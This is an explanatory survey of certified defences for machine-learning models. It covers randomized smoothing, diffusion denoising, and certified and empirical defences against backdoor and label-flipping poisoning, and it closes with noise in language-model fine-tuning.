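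The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is useless if the votes are wrong or nearly evenly split. A network trained only on clean images does badly on the noisy copies because its training data contained nothing like them. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reports that smoothing an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 gave 12% clean accuracy and 4% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5, compared with 70% and 52% for a ResNet-50 trained on noisy images.

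Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images and minimised ordinary cross-entropy. Averaged over the noise, this loss is at least −log of the correct class's average probability. That average probability is a smooth stand-in for the class's vote share, so reducing the loss tends to raise p.

The noise level in training should match the level at prediction time. When Cohen and colleagues used different levels for the two, certified accuracy fell, and training with too little noise seemed worse than training with too much. Each row of the table therefore needs its own training run.

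### What a certificate costs

Nobody can compute p exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the likely winner.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on p that holds with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the bound is above one half, use it in place of p to compute the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

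Each certificate therefore has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The number of votes also limits the radius. If all n votes agree, the lower bound on p is 0.001^(1/n), which is about 0.99993 for n = 100,000, so the radius can't exceed 3.8s. That limit is 0.95 at s = 0.25 and 1.9 at s = 0.5, which explains the zeros in the table. Raising it to 5s would take about 24 million votes per image.

Certifying one image on a single graphics card took 110 seconds for ImageNet and 15 seconds for CIFAR-10. Predicting without a radius is much faster. With 100 votes, the ImageNet classifier at s = 0.25 took 0.15 seconds per image and classified 65% correctly. It abstained on 12% because the vote was too close, but it would have misclassified most of those anyway. However, an attacker who stays just inside the certified radius may be able to make the vote close and cause many more abstentions.

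### Denoising instead of retraining

A developer who already has a good classifier can avoid retraining it by removing most of the noise from each copy before classification. Salman and colleagues put a denoiser, a separate network trained to restore the clean image, in front of a fixed classifier. The proof holds for any base classifier, so it also applies to the denoiser and classifier together. The denoiser only has to remove the Gaussian noise that the defender added, not the attacker's change.

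Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with two losses. Mean squared error compares the restored image with the original pixel by pixel. The stability loss measures whether the classifier gives both images the same label, so it ignores errors that don't affect the classifier. On CIFAR-10, training with the stability loss gave higher certified accuracy. Training with this loss normally requires gradients from the classifier, but they found that denoisers trained on stand-in classifiers also worked for classifiers they could only query. They defended commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai this way. Each vote would require a separate query to the service.

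On ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from 4% to 33% with access to the classifier's gradients and to 31% without. The network trained on noise reached 52%, and its clean accuracy was also higher, at 70% compared with 60% and 56% for the denoiser. The method still requires training, because each noise level needs its own denoiser.

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, avoided training altogether by using a public diffusion model as the denoiser. Diffusion models generate images by removing Gaussian noise over many steps, so their developers have already trained them on every noise level. For each vote, the method works as follows:

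1. Add Gaussian noise of level s to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step with the same ratio of noise to image. If the noisy image at that step keeps a share α of the original's variance, then s² = (1 − α)/α.
3. Multiply the noisy image by √α and run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the result with an ordinary classifier.

Running the denoising model once is enough, even though generating an image from scratch takes hundreds of steps. Repeated denoising lowered the classifier's accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the first step already uses all the available information about the image, and that later steps add new noise and details that were not in the original.

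The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in per cent. The second row gives the highest value at each radius among eight earlier methods that train a special base classifier.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on Gaussian noise (Cohen and colleagues) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 12 |
| Best specially trained classifier | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
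| Custom denoiser (Salman and colleagues) | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Diffusion denoiser (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Diffusion denoiser, clean accuracy | 82.8 | 77.1 | 77.1 | 60.0 | 60.0 |

The diffusion denoiser is far ahead at small radii but far behind at a radius of 3.0. Carlini and colleagues claim it beats every earlier defence up to a radius of 2, but in their own results one specially trained classifier is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0.

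Some of the advantage at small radii comes from a better classifier. Carlini and colleagues used a network with 305 million parameters that scores 88.6% on clean images, whereas Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50. This is still a practical benefit of the method, because a developer can switch to a better classifier without training it on noise. Denoising and voting at the lowest noise level reduce clean accuracy from 88.6% to 82.8%.

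Retraining still helps a little. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, fine-tuning the classifier raised certified accuracy from 63.0% to 65.5% and clean accuracy from 88.1% to 91.2%. A likely reason is that denoised images differ from the clean images used to train the classifier. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses this mismatch. *Adversarial Robustification via Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) adapts the denoiser to the task using a few synthetic images. It reports better certified robustness for CLIP, a general-purpose image and text model, with no training data and no loss of accuracy.

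### The cost at prediction time

Without retraining, each vote takes more computation. For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues ran a diffusion model with 552 million parameters before the classifier, on 10,000 noisy copies of each image. They report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image in batches of 32. Certifying one image therefore takes about eight minutes if that figure covers a whole batch, or about four hours if it covers a single noisy copy. Their CIFAR-10 system handled 825 copies per second, so the 100,000 votes for one image took about two minutes. At that speed, certifying all 10,000 test images at one noise level would take 14 days on a single graphics card.

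*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tries to replace most of the votes with a calculation. It approximates the network by a linear function near each input and works out how the noise affects the output. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast as ordinary smoothing. On CIFAR-10, its certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 3.0 is 81.0%, versus 29.2% for the best earlier method in its comparison.

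That comparison may be unreliable because smoothing noise is large, and a linear approximation that works close to an image may be poor across its noisy copies. The figures also can't be compared directly with the ℓ2 results above, because an ℓ1 limit of the same size is much stricter. A change of ℓ2 length 0.5 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ1 length of about 28.

### Smoothing the training set against backdoors

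A certificate for test inputs doesn't help if an attacker has planted a backdoor, because the votes then come from a poisoned model. *RAB* (Weber, Xu and colleagues, 2020) extends smoothing to the training set. It treats training a model and classifying an image as one function whose input includes every training image. If the function's answer rarely changes when random noise alters the training images, that answer can't depend on a small trigger in some of them.

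The method has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the training set and add independent Gaussian noise to every image in each copy.
2. Train one model on each copy.
3. For each model, generate one noise pattern, using a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the model file as the random seed. Add this pattern to every image the model classifies.
4. Classify a test image with all N models, take the majority vote and calculate bounds on the vote shares.

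Step 3 is necessary because the models were trained only on noisy images. Without it, certified accuracy at small radii on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, was about 20% instead of 80%. Deriving the pattern from the model file makes it a fixed part of each model, so the certificate doesn't have to account for a second source of randomness.

The radius formula is the same as for test images, except that it limits the attacker's changes to the whole training set. If an attacker adds the same trigger, with ℓ2 length t, to r training images, the prediction is certified when

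t·√r < (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)),

where p and q are the bounds on the shares of the winner and the runner-up.

Each copy keeps the same noise throughout training. Drawing fresh noise every epoch would weaken the certificate, because the model would train on the same trigger under many independent noise patterns. By the same formula, 100 epochs of fresh noise would shrink the largest certifiable trigger to a tenth of its size.

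### What the backdoor certificate guarantees

The guarantee is narrower than immunity to backdoors. The model would have given the same answer if the triggers had been absent from the training images but the attacker's wrong labels had remained. Suppose an attacker puts a small mark on 20 photographs of cats and labels them as dogs. The certificate guarantees the same answer from a model trained on those 20 photographs without the mark, still labelled as dogs. It does not cover attacks that only flip labels, which require a defence that randomises the labels instead.

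Weber and colleagues tested triggers with an ℓ2 length of 0.1. A trigger of that size could change one pixel of a greyscale MNIST image by a tenth of the brightness range. A white patch of 3 × 3 pixels on a black background has a length of 3, thirty times as large.

The number of models also limits the guarantee, as the number of votes did before. The experiments used 1,000 models for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 200 for ImageNette. With s = 0.2, as on CIFAR-10, a unanimous vote of 1,000 models gives a radius of about 0.49, which covers a trigger of length 0.1 in at most 24 training images. With 200 models, the maximum is about 13 images.

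These limits are less severe in these experiments because the training sets were tiny. Weber and colleagues fine-tuned pre-trained networks on 0.1% of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 training data (60 and 50 images) and 1% of ImageNette. The certificate covers only this fine-tuning data, so it doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the pre-trained network. If an attacker poisoned 1% of the full CIFAR-10 training set, or 500 images, certification would need a radius of at least 2.24, more than four times the largest radius that 1,000 models can certify at this noise level.

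### Accuracy with 1,000 models

The table gives accuracy in per cent for the one-pixel trigger. The last three columns count only test images on which the attack succeeded against an ordinary model, so that model would score zero on them. Activation clustering is an existing defence that removes training images with unusual internal representations and gives no guarantee.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, RAB | Certified, RAB | Correct under attack, RAB | Correct under attack, activation clustering |
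|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 92.7 | 92.6 | 23.5 | 41.2 | 64.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.9 | 56.7 | 24.5 | 42.9 | 31.4 |
| ImageNette | 93.0 | 91.6 | 15.9 | 38.6 | 44.7 |

RAB reduces clean accuracy only slightly, but it certifies fewer than one in four of the attacked images. It classifies about 40% of them correctly, more than activation clustering does on CIFAR-10 but fewer on the other two datasets. The low clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is probably due to the 50 training images.

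The computation is hard to justify outside such small experiments. Fine-tuning 1,000 models on 50 images each processes as many images per epoch as training one model on all of CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning each model on the full training set would take 1,000 times as much computation. The developer can train the models in parallel, but has to store them all and run every one for each prediction.

Weber and colleagues hoped that limiting the influence of single examples during training would make the votes more stable. They tried differentially private training, which limits that influence by design, but certified accuracy didn't improve significantly.

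### An exact version for nearest neighbours

The vote doesn't require sampling for a K-nearest-neighbour classifier, a simple type that finds the K training examples most similar to the input and returns their most common label. It has no training step, so adding noise to the training set only changes the distances between the input and the stored examples.

With Gaussian noise, the probability distribution of each distance is known. Weber and colleagues group the distances into 200 levels and list the possible label counts among the K nearest examples, such as two spam messages and one ordinary message. For each label, they add up the probabilities of all the cases in which it wins. The result is exact for the grouped distances, so it has no sampling error and the number of votes doesn't limit the radius.

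Certifying one input with K = 3 took 2.5 seconds, which was two to three times as fast as using 1,000 neural networks on MNIST and six to seven times as fast on CIFAR-10. However, the computing time grows with the square of the number of training examples and exponentially with the number of classes. When K = 1, it can instead grow in proportion to the number of examples.

The method works better on tabular data than on images. On Spambase, which has 4,601 emails, each described by 57 numbers, clean accuracy fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%, and certified accuracy was between 33% and 42% depending on the trigger. Nearest neighbours are poor classifiers of raw images to begin with. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 22.0% to 18.8%, and the method certified less than 2% of the attacked images.

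### Friendly noise with one training run

*Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise* (Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) presents a defence against poisoning that uses noise and requires training only one model. The defence targets attacks that leave the labels correct and change the images too slightly to notice. In one such attack, the poisoned images push the network's weights in nearly the same direction as a wrongly labelled copy of the attacker's target image would. The attacker has to tune each change precisely to achieve this, so adding noise to the poisoned images can break the attack.

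Large random noise would do that, but it would also lower accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore combine two kinds of noise:

1. Train the network normally for about five epochs.
2. For each training image, search for the largest change, within a size limit, that barely affects the network's output. Store this "friendly" noise.
3. For the rest of training, add the stored noise to each image, plus a small amount of fresh random noise at every step.

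The search in step 2 minimises

KL(f(x + ε), f(x)) − λ‖ε‖,

where ε is the change, KL measures the difference between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and λ determines how strongly the search favours large changes. It mostly alters regions of the image where the network is insensitive to noise. Timing matters because the network needs some training before its predictions are a useful guide, while the attack takes effect if the defence starts too late.

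The friendly noise is fixed, so an attacker who knows the method could try to anticipate it. The fresh noise makes this harder, because the poisoned images would have to work under a huge number of random patterns. Liu and colleagues report that attacks designed with knowledge of the defence failed and that test accuracy fell only slightly. They also found that noise computed with one network design protected networks with other designs.

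The method adds little computation compared with RAB. Each search step needs about one gradient per training image, roughly the work of one epoch, so ten steps would add about ten epochs to a run. But the method offers no guarantee, because training a single model under one sequence of random noise produces only one vote, which is too few to estimate a vote share. A stronger attack could therefore defeat the method.

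### Separating a defence's cost from other effects

Researchers usually measure how much a backdoor defence lowers clean accuracy by comparing a poisoned model before and after the defence. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) argue in *TARE* that this comparison mixes up several effects, because the defence might lower the accuracy of any model, poisoned or not, and the poisoned model may have started with unusually low or high accuracy.

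Their remedy is a never-poisoned twin, a second model trained with the same recipe, learning rate schedule and random seed, but without the attack. The researcher applies the same defence to both. The twin's loss is called the tare, after the weight of an empty container, and

reported cost = tare + additional loss on the poisoned model.

Suppose a defence lowers a poisoned model's accuracy from 91% to 89%, and that of the same model trained on clean data from 93% to 92%. The poisoned model loses two points, but one of them has nothing to do with the backdoor, because the clean model loses it too. The other point may not come from removing the backdoor either, since the models started two points apart and the defence may affect weaker models differently.

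In one set of experiments on CIFAR-10, seven of eight defences lowered the twin's accuracy by 0.13 to 5.70 points, and the eighth usually destroyed it. Xu and colleagues sometimes left up to ten poisoned images in the twin's training set because the benchmark software doesn't accept zero, but they checked that attacks on the twin almost always failed.

Xu and colleagues also showed that starting with an undertrained model can make a harmful defence look helpful. For three attacks, the benchmark trains models with a learning rate that never falls, which leaves their accuracy unusually low. In one experiment, fine-tuning and two related defences then raised the twin's accuracy by an average of 1.84 points. When they changed only the learning rate schedule, the same defences lowered it by 0.78 points, so much of the apparent gain came from training that the model should have had earlier.

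Weber and colleagues tested RAB, a noise-based defence, against three triggers on CIFAR-10. They reported clean accuracy 2.6 to 3.7 points lower than that of ordinary models trained on poisoned data. RAB's clean accuracy was nearly constant, at 56.7% to 56.8%, while the ordinary models ranged from 59.4% to 60.5%, so almost all the variation in the gap came from the ordinary models. A developer could measure the accuracy lost to the noise itself by applying RAB to an unpoisoned training set and comparing the result with one ordinary model trained on the same data.

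## Random label flips as a certified defence against label-flipping attacks

In *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues add random noise to the labels instead of the images to certify predictions against attackers who change only labels, for example by marking spam as harmless email. For a simple linear classifier, they can calculate the result of a vote among models trained on noisy copies of the data without training each model. However, the classifier's features must be obtained without using the labels. A later method that uses voting without added noise certifies more flips and keeps higher accuracy.

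### The certificate and where it comes from

As in RAB, one model trains on each noisy copy of the training set and the models vote, but here the noise flips each label with probability q. Suppose there are two classes, and let p be the winning class's share of the vote over all possible flips. The prediction stays the same if an attacker changes up to r labels, where

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q)·log(q/(1 − q))).

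Both logarithms are negative, so the limit is positive. The guarantee also means that if an attacker has already changed up to r labels in the developer's data, the original labels would have led to the same prediction. It applies to each test input separately, even if the attacker chooses a different set of labels to flip for each one. Rosenfeld and colleagues argue that this suits decisions such as loans or parole, where a guarantee about average accuracy is little help to the individual.

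The proof compares the noisy labels before and after the attack. Suppose the attacker changes one label from 0 to 1. Before the attack, that label is 0 in a share 1 − q of the noisy copies and 1 in a share q. Afterwards the shares are swapped. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are, is then

(1 − q)·log((1 − q)/q) + q·log(q/(1 − q)) = (1 − 2q)·log((1 − q)/q).

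Because the flips are independent, r changed labels give r times this amount, and unchanged labels add nothing.

The next step is to find how much divergence an attacker needs to change the vote. Training a model and classifying the test input turns each set of noisy labels into a single vote, and no such processing can increase the divergence. To change the result, the attacker must push the winner's share from p down to one half or less. The divergence between an even vote and one with share p is

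½·log(0.5/p) + ½·log(0.5/(1 − p)) = −½·log(4p(1 − p)).

If the r changed labels produce less divergence than this, they can't change the result. Rearranging gives the formula for r. The argument doesn't depend on how the models are trained, so it holds for any learning algorithm.

The formula is conservative. Rosenfeld and colleagues also describe an exact counting method that certifies about twice as many flips for the same vote share, although the preparatory calculation can require a lot of computation. With more than two classes, the flips are symmetric and each label the attacker changes produces more divergence, so the same vote share certifies fewer flips. At q = 0.1, each changed label produces about 2.2 times as much divergence with ten classes as with two.

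### More noise, fewer agreeing votes

The table shows how many flips the two-class formula certifies.

| Noise rate q | p = 0.8 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 | p = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 11 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 6 | 19 | 48 |
| 0.45 | 11 | 25 | 80 | 194 |

At p = 0.99, raising the noise rate q from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the certificate from 0 flips to 4. But the extra wrong labels also make the models disagree more, and if this lowers p to 0.8, the certificate falls back to 0. At q = 0.5, the formula would allow any number of flips, but the labels would be completely random and the vote evenly split.

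Training many models and counting their votes would certify very little. If 1,000 models trained at q = 0.3 all agreed, a developer could be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.993, which certifies 5 flips. Unanimous agreement among 100,000 models would certify 12. To certify 1,000 flips at this noise rate, the losing share of the vote would have to be below about 10⁻²⁹⁵, which no experiment could measure.

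### How least squares replaces the training runs

Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this problem by using a classifier for which they can bound the vote mathematically. A fixed function first turns every input into a list of features. The classifier then fits the labels, coded as 0 and 1, with a weighted sum of the features, using least squares and a penalty on large weights. For a new input, the fitted score is

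α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + … + αₙyₙ,

where y₁ to yₙ are the training labels. The classifier predicts class 1 if the score is at least ½.

The coefficients α depend on the features of the training inputs and the new input, but not on the labels. They are given by α = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹h, where each row of X holds one training example's features, h holds the new input's features, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Flipping a label therefore changes only one term in the sum and doesn't require refitting the model. Most of the matrix calculation is the same for every test input, so it needs to be done only once.

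The losing share of the vote is now the probability that a sum of independent random terms falls on the wrong side of ½. The Chernoff bound limits this probability. If the predicted class is 1, then for any t > 0

P(score ≤ ½) ≤ e^(t/2) × the product over all i of E[e^(−tαᵢyᵢ)].

Each average E covers only two cases, flipped and not flipped, so it is easy to calculate. The algorithm searches for the t that gives the lowest bound and puts the result into the formula for r. This involves no sampling, so the certificate cannot be wrong because of an unlucky sample, as those of Cohen and colleagues can.

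Suppose a prediction depends on 100 training labels, all equal to 1 and each with a coefficient of 0.01. The score is the share of those labels that remain unflipped. At q = 0.3, the Chernoff bound on the losing share is (4 × 0.3 × 0.7)⁵⁰, or about 0.00016, which certifies 10 flips. At q = 0.0001, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁷⁰, which certifies 21 flips. So when the labels that matter already agree, a very low noise rate can give the better certificate. Rosenfeld and colleagues needed high-precision arithmetic to handle such small probabilities, and below a noise rate of 0.0001 the optimisation quickly required too much computation.

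An attacker in this example would need 51 flips to push the score below ½. With two classes and a fixed penalty, a developer can find that number exactly without any noise, by sorting the labels by how far flipping each one moves the score and then counting the flips needed to cross ½. Rosenfeld and colleagues use the same ordering to attack their own defence. The general proof, which covers any learning algorithm, depends on the noise, but for this linear classifier the noise mainly proves robustness that the classifier already has.

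### Features from somewhere else

The shortcut works only if the attacker can't influence the features. If a network learned the features from the poisoned labels, flipping a label would also change the coefficients, and the score would no longer be a simple sum. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore took their features from other data or learned them without labels. For instance, to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, they used the 50 features of a small network trained on the other eight digits.

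The classifier has only 50 adjustable weights for 13,007 training labels, so it can't memorise individual wrong labels, which removes the main danger of fixed label noise. But it also can't learn new features, so its accuracy depends heavily on how well the borrowed features suit the task.

Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that their method also defends against attacks that alter images and leave the labels correct. They argue that changing an image until it no longer matches its label is equivalent to changing the label. Their proof doesn't cover these attacks, because it holds the training features fixed, and altering an image would change its features and therefore the coefficients.

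The computation per prediction grows in proportion to the number of training labels, but on most datasets certifying an input did not take noticeably longer than classifying it with a neural network.

### Results on images and film reviews

For the 1s and 7s in MNIST, the defended classifier reached 94.5% clean accuracy, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network. Part of this gap comes from the penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, clean accuracy was almost 100%, but the certificates were much weaker.

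The table gives accuracy in per cent at different numbers of label flips. The figures for the undefended network are accuracy under an actual attack, and those for the defended classifier are certified accuracy.

| Classifier | 1 flip | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, under attack | 99.0 | 91.6 | 46.7 | 15.0 | 0.7 |
| q = 0.3 | 94.0 | 89.2 | 74.7 | 57.3 | 40.9 |
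| q = 0.4 | 86.6 | 82.5 | 71.5 | 62.8 | 50.7 |
| q = 0.475 | 72.9 | 71.2 | 68.7 | 66.7 | 63.8 |

The defence is clearly ahead at 500 flips, just under 4% of the labels. At 100 flips the undefended network still has the higher figure, though a better attack might lower it, since Rosenfeld and colleagues call their attacks on the undefended models "quite rudimentary". The highest noise rate does best against large attacks, but 63.8% isn't impressive when always giving the same answer would score about 50% on this task and no attack could change that score.

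The Dogfish dataset contains 1,800 training images of dogs and fish. With at most 23 label flips per prediction, an attacker can defeat over 99% of the undefended model's predictions. With q = 0.0001, the defended classifier has a certified accuracy of 81.3% against 23 flips, which falls to roughly 50% at about 100 flips.

At this noise rate, a noisy copy of the training set averages only 0.18 flipped labels, and 84% of copies would be identical to the original. At higher rates, the defence certified fewer images for every attack size of ten or more flips. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the more easily label flips change an undefended classifier, the less noise the defence should use.

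The noise leaves most copies unchanged, so it seems unlikely to account for such a large improvement by itself. The undefended model used a different pre-trained network and a different loss, so some of the gain probably comes from the defended model's features and least-squares loss. A fairer test would attack the same least-squares classifier with and without the noise.

The results on CIFAR-10 were weaker. The features came from SimCLR, which learns from unlabelled images by giving altered versions of the same image similar representations. At q = 0.012, the best noise rate in the published results, certified accuracy was 71.8% against one flip and fell to 50% at 175 flips, or 0.35% of the labels. At 400 flips it was 12%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing.

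Clean accuracy alone is a poor guide to choosing q. On IMDB, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, clean accuracy was 79.1% at q = 0.01 and 79.0% at q = 0.1. Raising q from 0.01 to 0.1 increased certified accuracy against ten flips from 59.8% to 70.3%, but reduced it against 300 flips from 44.1% to 21.4%. At 200 flips, no noise rate certified even half of the reviews.

### Voting over separate parts of the data

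*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) limits an attacker's influence without adding wrong labels. It splits the training set into k separate parts, trains one model on each and combines their predictions by vote. Each example belongs to only one part, so changing its label can affect only one model.

The certificate comes from counting votes. In the worst case, each flip moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If 700 of 1,000 models vote for "cat" and 200 for "dog", the prediction is safe against 250 flips, or 249 if ties go to "dog". The guarantee is exact, but it requires deterministic training, so Levine and Feizi sort the examples and fix the random seed for each model. They assign images to parts by their position in a sorted list, so a changed label can't move an image to another part.

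Splitting the data leaves each model with very few labels, only 50 per model when CIFAR-10 is split into 1,000 parts. To compensate, Levine and Feizi learn features once from all the images without labels, again using SimCLR for CIFAR-10, and train only a small classifier on each part. The median certificate in the table is the number of flips at which certified accuracy is 50%. Training time is the total for all the small classifiers on a single graphics card, excluding feature learning.

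| Dataset | Parts | Single-model accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certificate (flips) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 80.8 | 95.6 | 485 | 3 hours |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 57.7 | 93.9 | 645 | 8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 89.1 | 90.9 | 25 | 47 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 86.3 | 90.3 | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 392 | 5.5 hours |

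The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, because each flip can affect a different model. More parts raise this limit but leave less data for each model, which lowers accuracy. On CIFAR-10, going from 50 to 1,000 parts lowers accuracy by only 1.9 points.

Partition voting gives higher accuracy and larger certificates than random flips. On CIFAR-10, it certified half of the test images against 392 flips, compared with 175 for random flips, and its clean accuracy was 89.0%. Both methods used SimCLR features on CIFAR-10, so learning features without labels can't by itself explain the low accuracy that Rosenfeld and colleagues obtained with random flips. On all ten MNIST digits, random flips gave less than 60% clean accuracy and a median certificate below 200.

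Training 1,000 classifiers takes less compute than one might expect, because the parts don't overlap. One epoch for all of them processes each labelled image once, as one epoch for a single model would. The small classifiers can also train in parallel.

Randomly chosen subsets would give almost the same protection as separate parts. In Levine and Feizi's example, with 60,000 training examples, 50 labels per model and 200 flips, a random subset has a 15.4% chance of containing a flipped label, while the flips can affect at most 16.7% of the separate parts. Separate parts are slightly more exposed in the worst case, but they give the developer an exact certificate from a limited number of models.

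In a special version for the 1s and 7s, Levine and Feizi first sorted the images into two clusters without using labels. Each label then counted as one vote on which cluster contained the 1s. This gave 95.5% accuracy, certified against 5,952 flips, or 45.8% of the labels. The high figure mainly shows how easy the task is, because the labels are needed only to name two groups that the images already form.

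If the attacker can also change images, the developer can't safely learn features from them, so each model must learn from its own part of the training data alone. With 50 parts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 70.2%, and half of the test images were certified against only 9 inserted or removed examples.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) concludes that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting and an extension of it come within a constant factor of the best possible robustness, provided the individual models learn from as little data as possible. Features or training methods that let the models learn from less data could therefore still raise the certificates.

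### Flipping the most influential labels during training

Adversarial training can also use wrong labels that the developer chooses deliberately. Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, introduce FLORAL, which applies this idea to a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM places the boundary between two classes using a weighted subset of the training examples, and the examples with the largest weights influence the boundary most. FLORAL repeats these steps:

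1. Rank the training examples by their current weights and select the most influential ones.
2. Flip the labels of a random half of the selected examples, leaving the rest of the training set as it was.
3. Take one gradient step with these labels, then adjust the weights so that they satisfy the SVM's constraints.

In every round, FLORAL chooses afresh which labels to flip, as DisturbLabel does, but it targets the labels that matter most instead of spreading the flips evenly across the training set. If a selected label was already wrong, the flip corrects it. Bal and colleagues report that FLORAL neutralised 25% to 35% of the poisoned labels in this way.

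FLORAL does not certify any predictions. Bal and colleagues prove that training settles at a stable solution if it starts close enough to one, but their proof doesn't bound the damage an attacker can do. The evidence for FLORAL's robustness comes from tests against particular attacks.

They tested FLORAL on IMDB film reviews, using features from RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model. The table shows accuracy, in per cent, on correctly labelled reviews at the end of training.

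| Poisoned training labels | FLORAL | Ordinary SVM | Fine-tuned RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.1 | 91.1 | 91.1 |
| 10% | 90.4 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| 25% | 89.0 | 88.9 | 86.1 |
| 40% | 86.4 | 85.8 | 77.2 |

At 40% poisoning, an ordinary SVM trained on the same features as FLORAL achieves nearly all of FLORAL's large accuracy gain over RoBERTa. The adversarial label flips add only about half a percentage point. They helped more on Moon, an artificial dataset of 2,000 two-dimensional points. With 25% of Moon's labels poisoned, FLORAL's final accuracy was 76.8%, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary SVM. On clean Moon data, FLORAL reached 96.6% and the SVM 96.8%.

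FLORAL trains only one classifier, but each gradient step uses a table of similarities between all pairs of training examples. With 25,000 examples, the table has 625 million entries. Bal and colleagues use an approximation to speed up the adjustment in step 3. The developer also has to tune the SVM's settings and choose how many labels to flip, which ranged from 1% to 25% of the training set in the experiments.

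### Bounding everything that training could produce

Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, certify ordinary neural network training without a vote. Their method calculates a range for each weight that contains every value an attacker could cause it to take. All the ranges start with zero width, because the initial weights are known. At every training step, the method calculates:

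1. The possible outputs for each example, given the current ranges of the weights.
2. The possible gradients, given those outputs and any label changes the attacker could make.
3. The largest and smallest average gradient if the attacker changes up to n labels in the batch.
4. The new range for every weight.

After training, a prediction is certified if the model predicts the same class for every combination of weights within the final ranges. The guarantee covers up to n changed labels in the whole training set. It assumes that the attack doesn't affect the initial weights, the order of the examples or settings such as the learning rate.

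To certify against label flips, the developer trains the network in the usual way, so the certificate itself doesn't reduce clean accuracy. But if the attacker can insert arbitrary examples, the developer has to limit the size of each example's gradient, which changes the training and could reduce accuracy. With simple ranges, each arithmetic operation takes at most four times as much computation as the ordinary one. The method also needs a separate gradient for every example, whereas ordinary training needs only the average gradient.

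The main weakness of range arithmetic is that its ranges, though valid, may become too wide to certify anything. Suppose a model has a single weight w, which is also its output, the loss is (w − y)² and the learning rate is 0.05. Each step changes w to w − 0.1(w − y), which shrinks any existing uncertainty about w by 10%. Range arithmetic treats the two appearances of w as unrelated, so the range grows by 10% instead. After 100 steps it is nearly 14,000 times as wide, even if the attacker makes no further changes.

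Sosnin and colleagues also propose more precise descriptions of the possible weights that include how the weights depend on one another. These reduce the excess width of the ranges but require solving an optimisation problem at every step, and the most precise version needs a very large amount of computation for large networks. The method also allows for n changed labels in every batch, although the attacker can change only n in total, which widens the ranges further.

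They suggest combining their method with partition voting. If every model in the vote could tolerate one changed label in its own part of the data for a given input, an attacker would need at least two flips to change each vote, and the certificate would roughly double. The short training runs on small parts might also keep the ranges narrow enough to be useful.

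## Noisy inputs and wrong answers in language-model training

Adding noise to a language model's inputs during fine-tuning can make an automated judge prefer its answers, but it doesn't seem to increase the model's knowledge. Wrong answers in the data for reinforcement learning are more harmful. Several experiments found that training tolerates a moderate share of them, but none showed that they improve the model.

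### Noise on word embeddings

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its first layer turns each token into an embedding, a list of d numbers. *NEFTune*, a method that Jain and colleagues published in 2023, adds fresh noise to these numbers at every step of fine-tuning. The change to each number is

ε·α/√(Ld),

where ε is a random number between −1 and 1, L is the number of tokens in the text, and α sets the strength of the noise. With α = 5, 100 tokens and d = 4,096, no number changes by more than about 0.008.

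Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, on a collection of instructions and answers called Alpaca, with and without added noise. An automated judge preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of an older model 29.8% of the time when it was trained without noise and 64.7% when it was trained with it. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. The noise also made the answers much longer, but forcing the model trained without noise to write more didn't reproduce the full gain.

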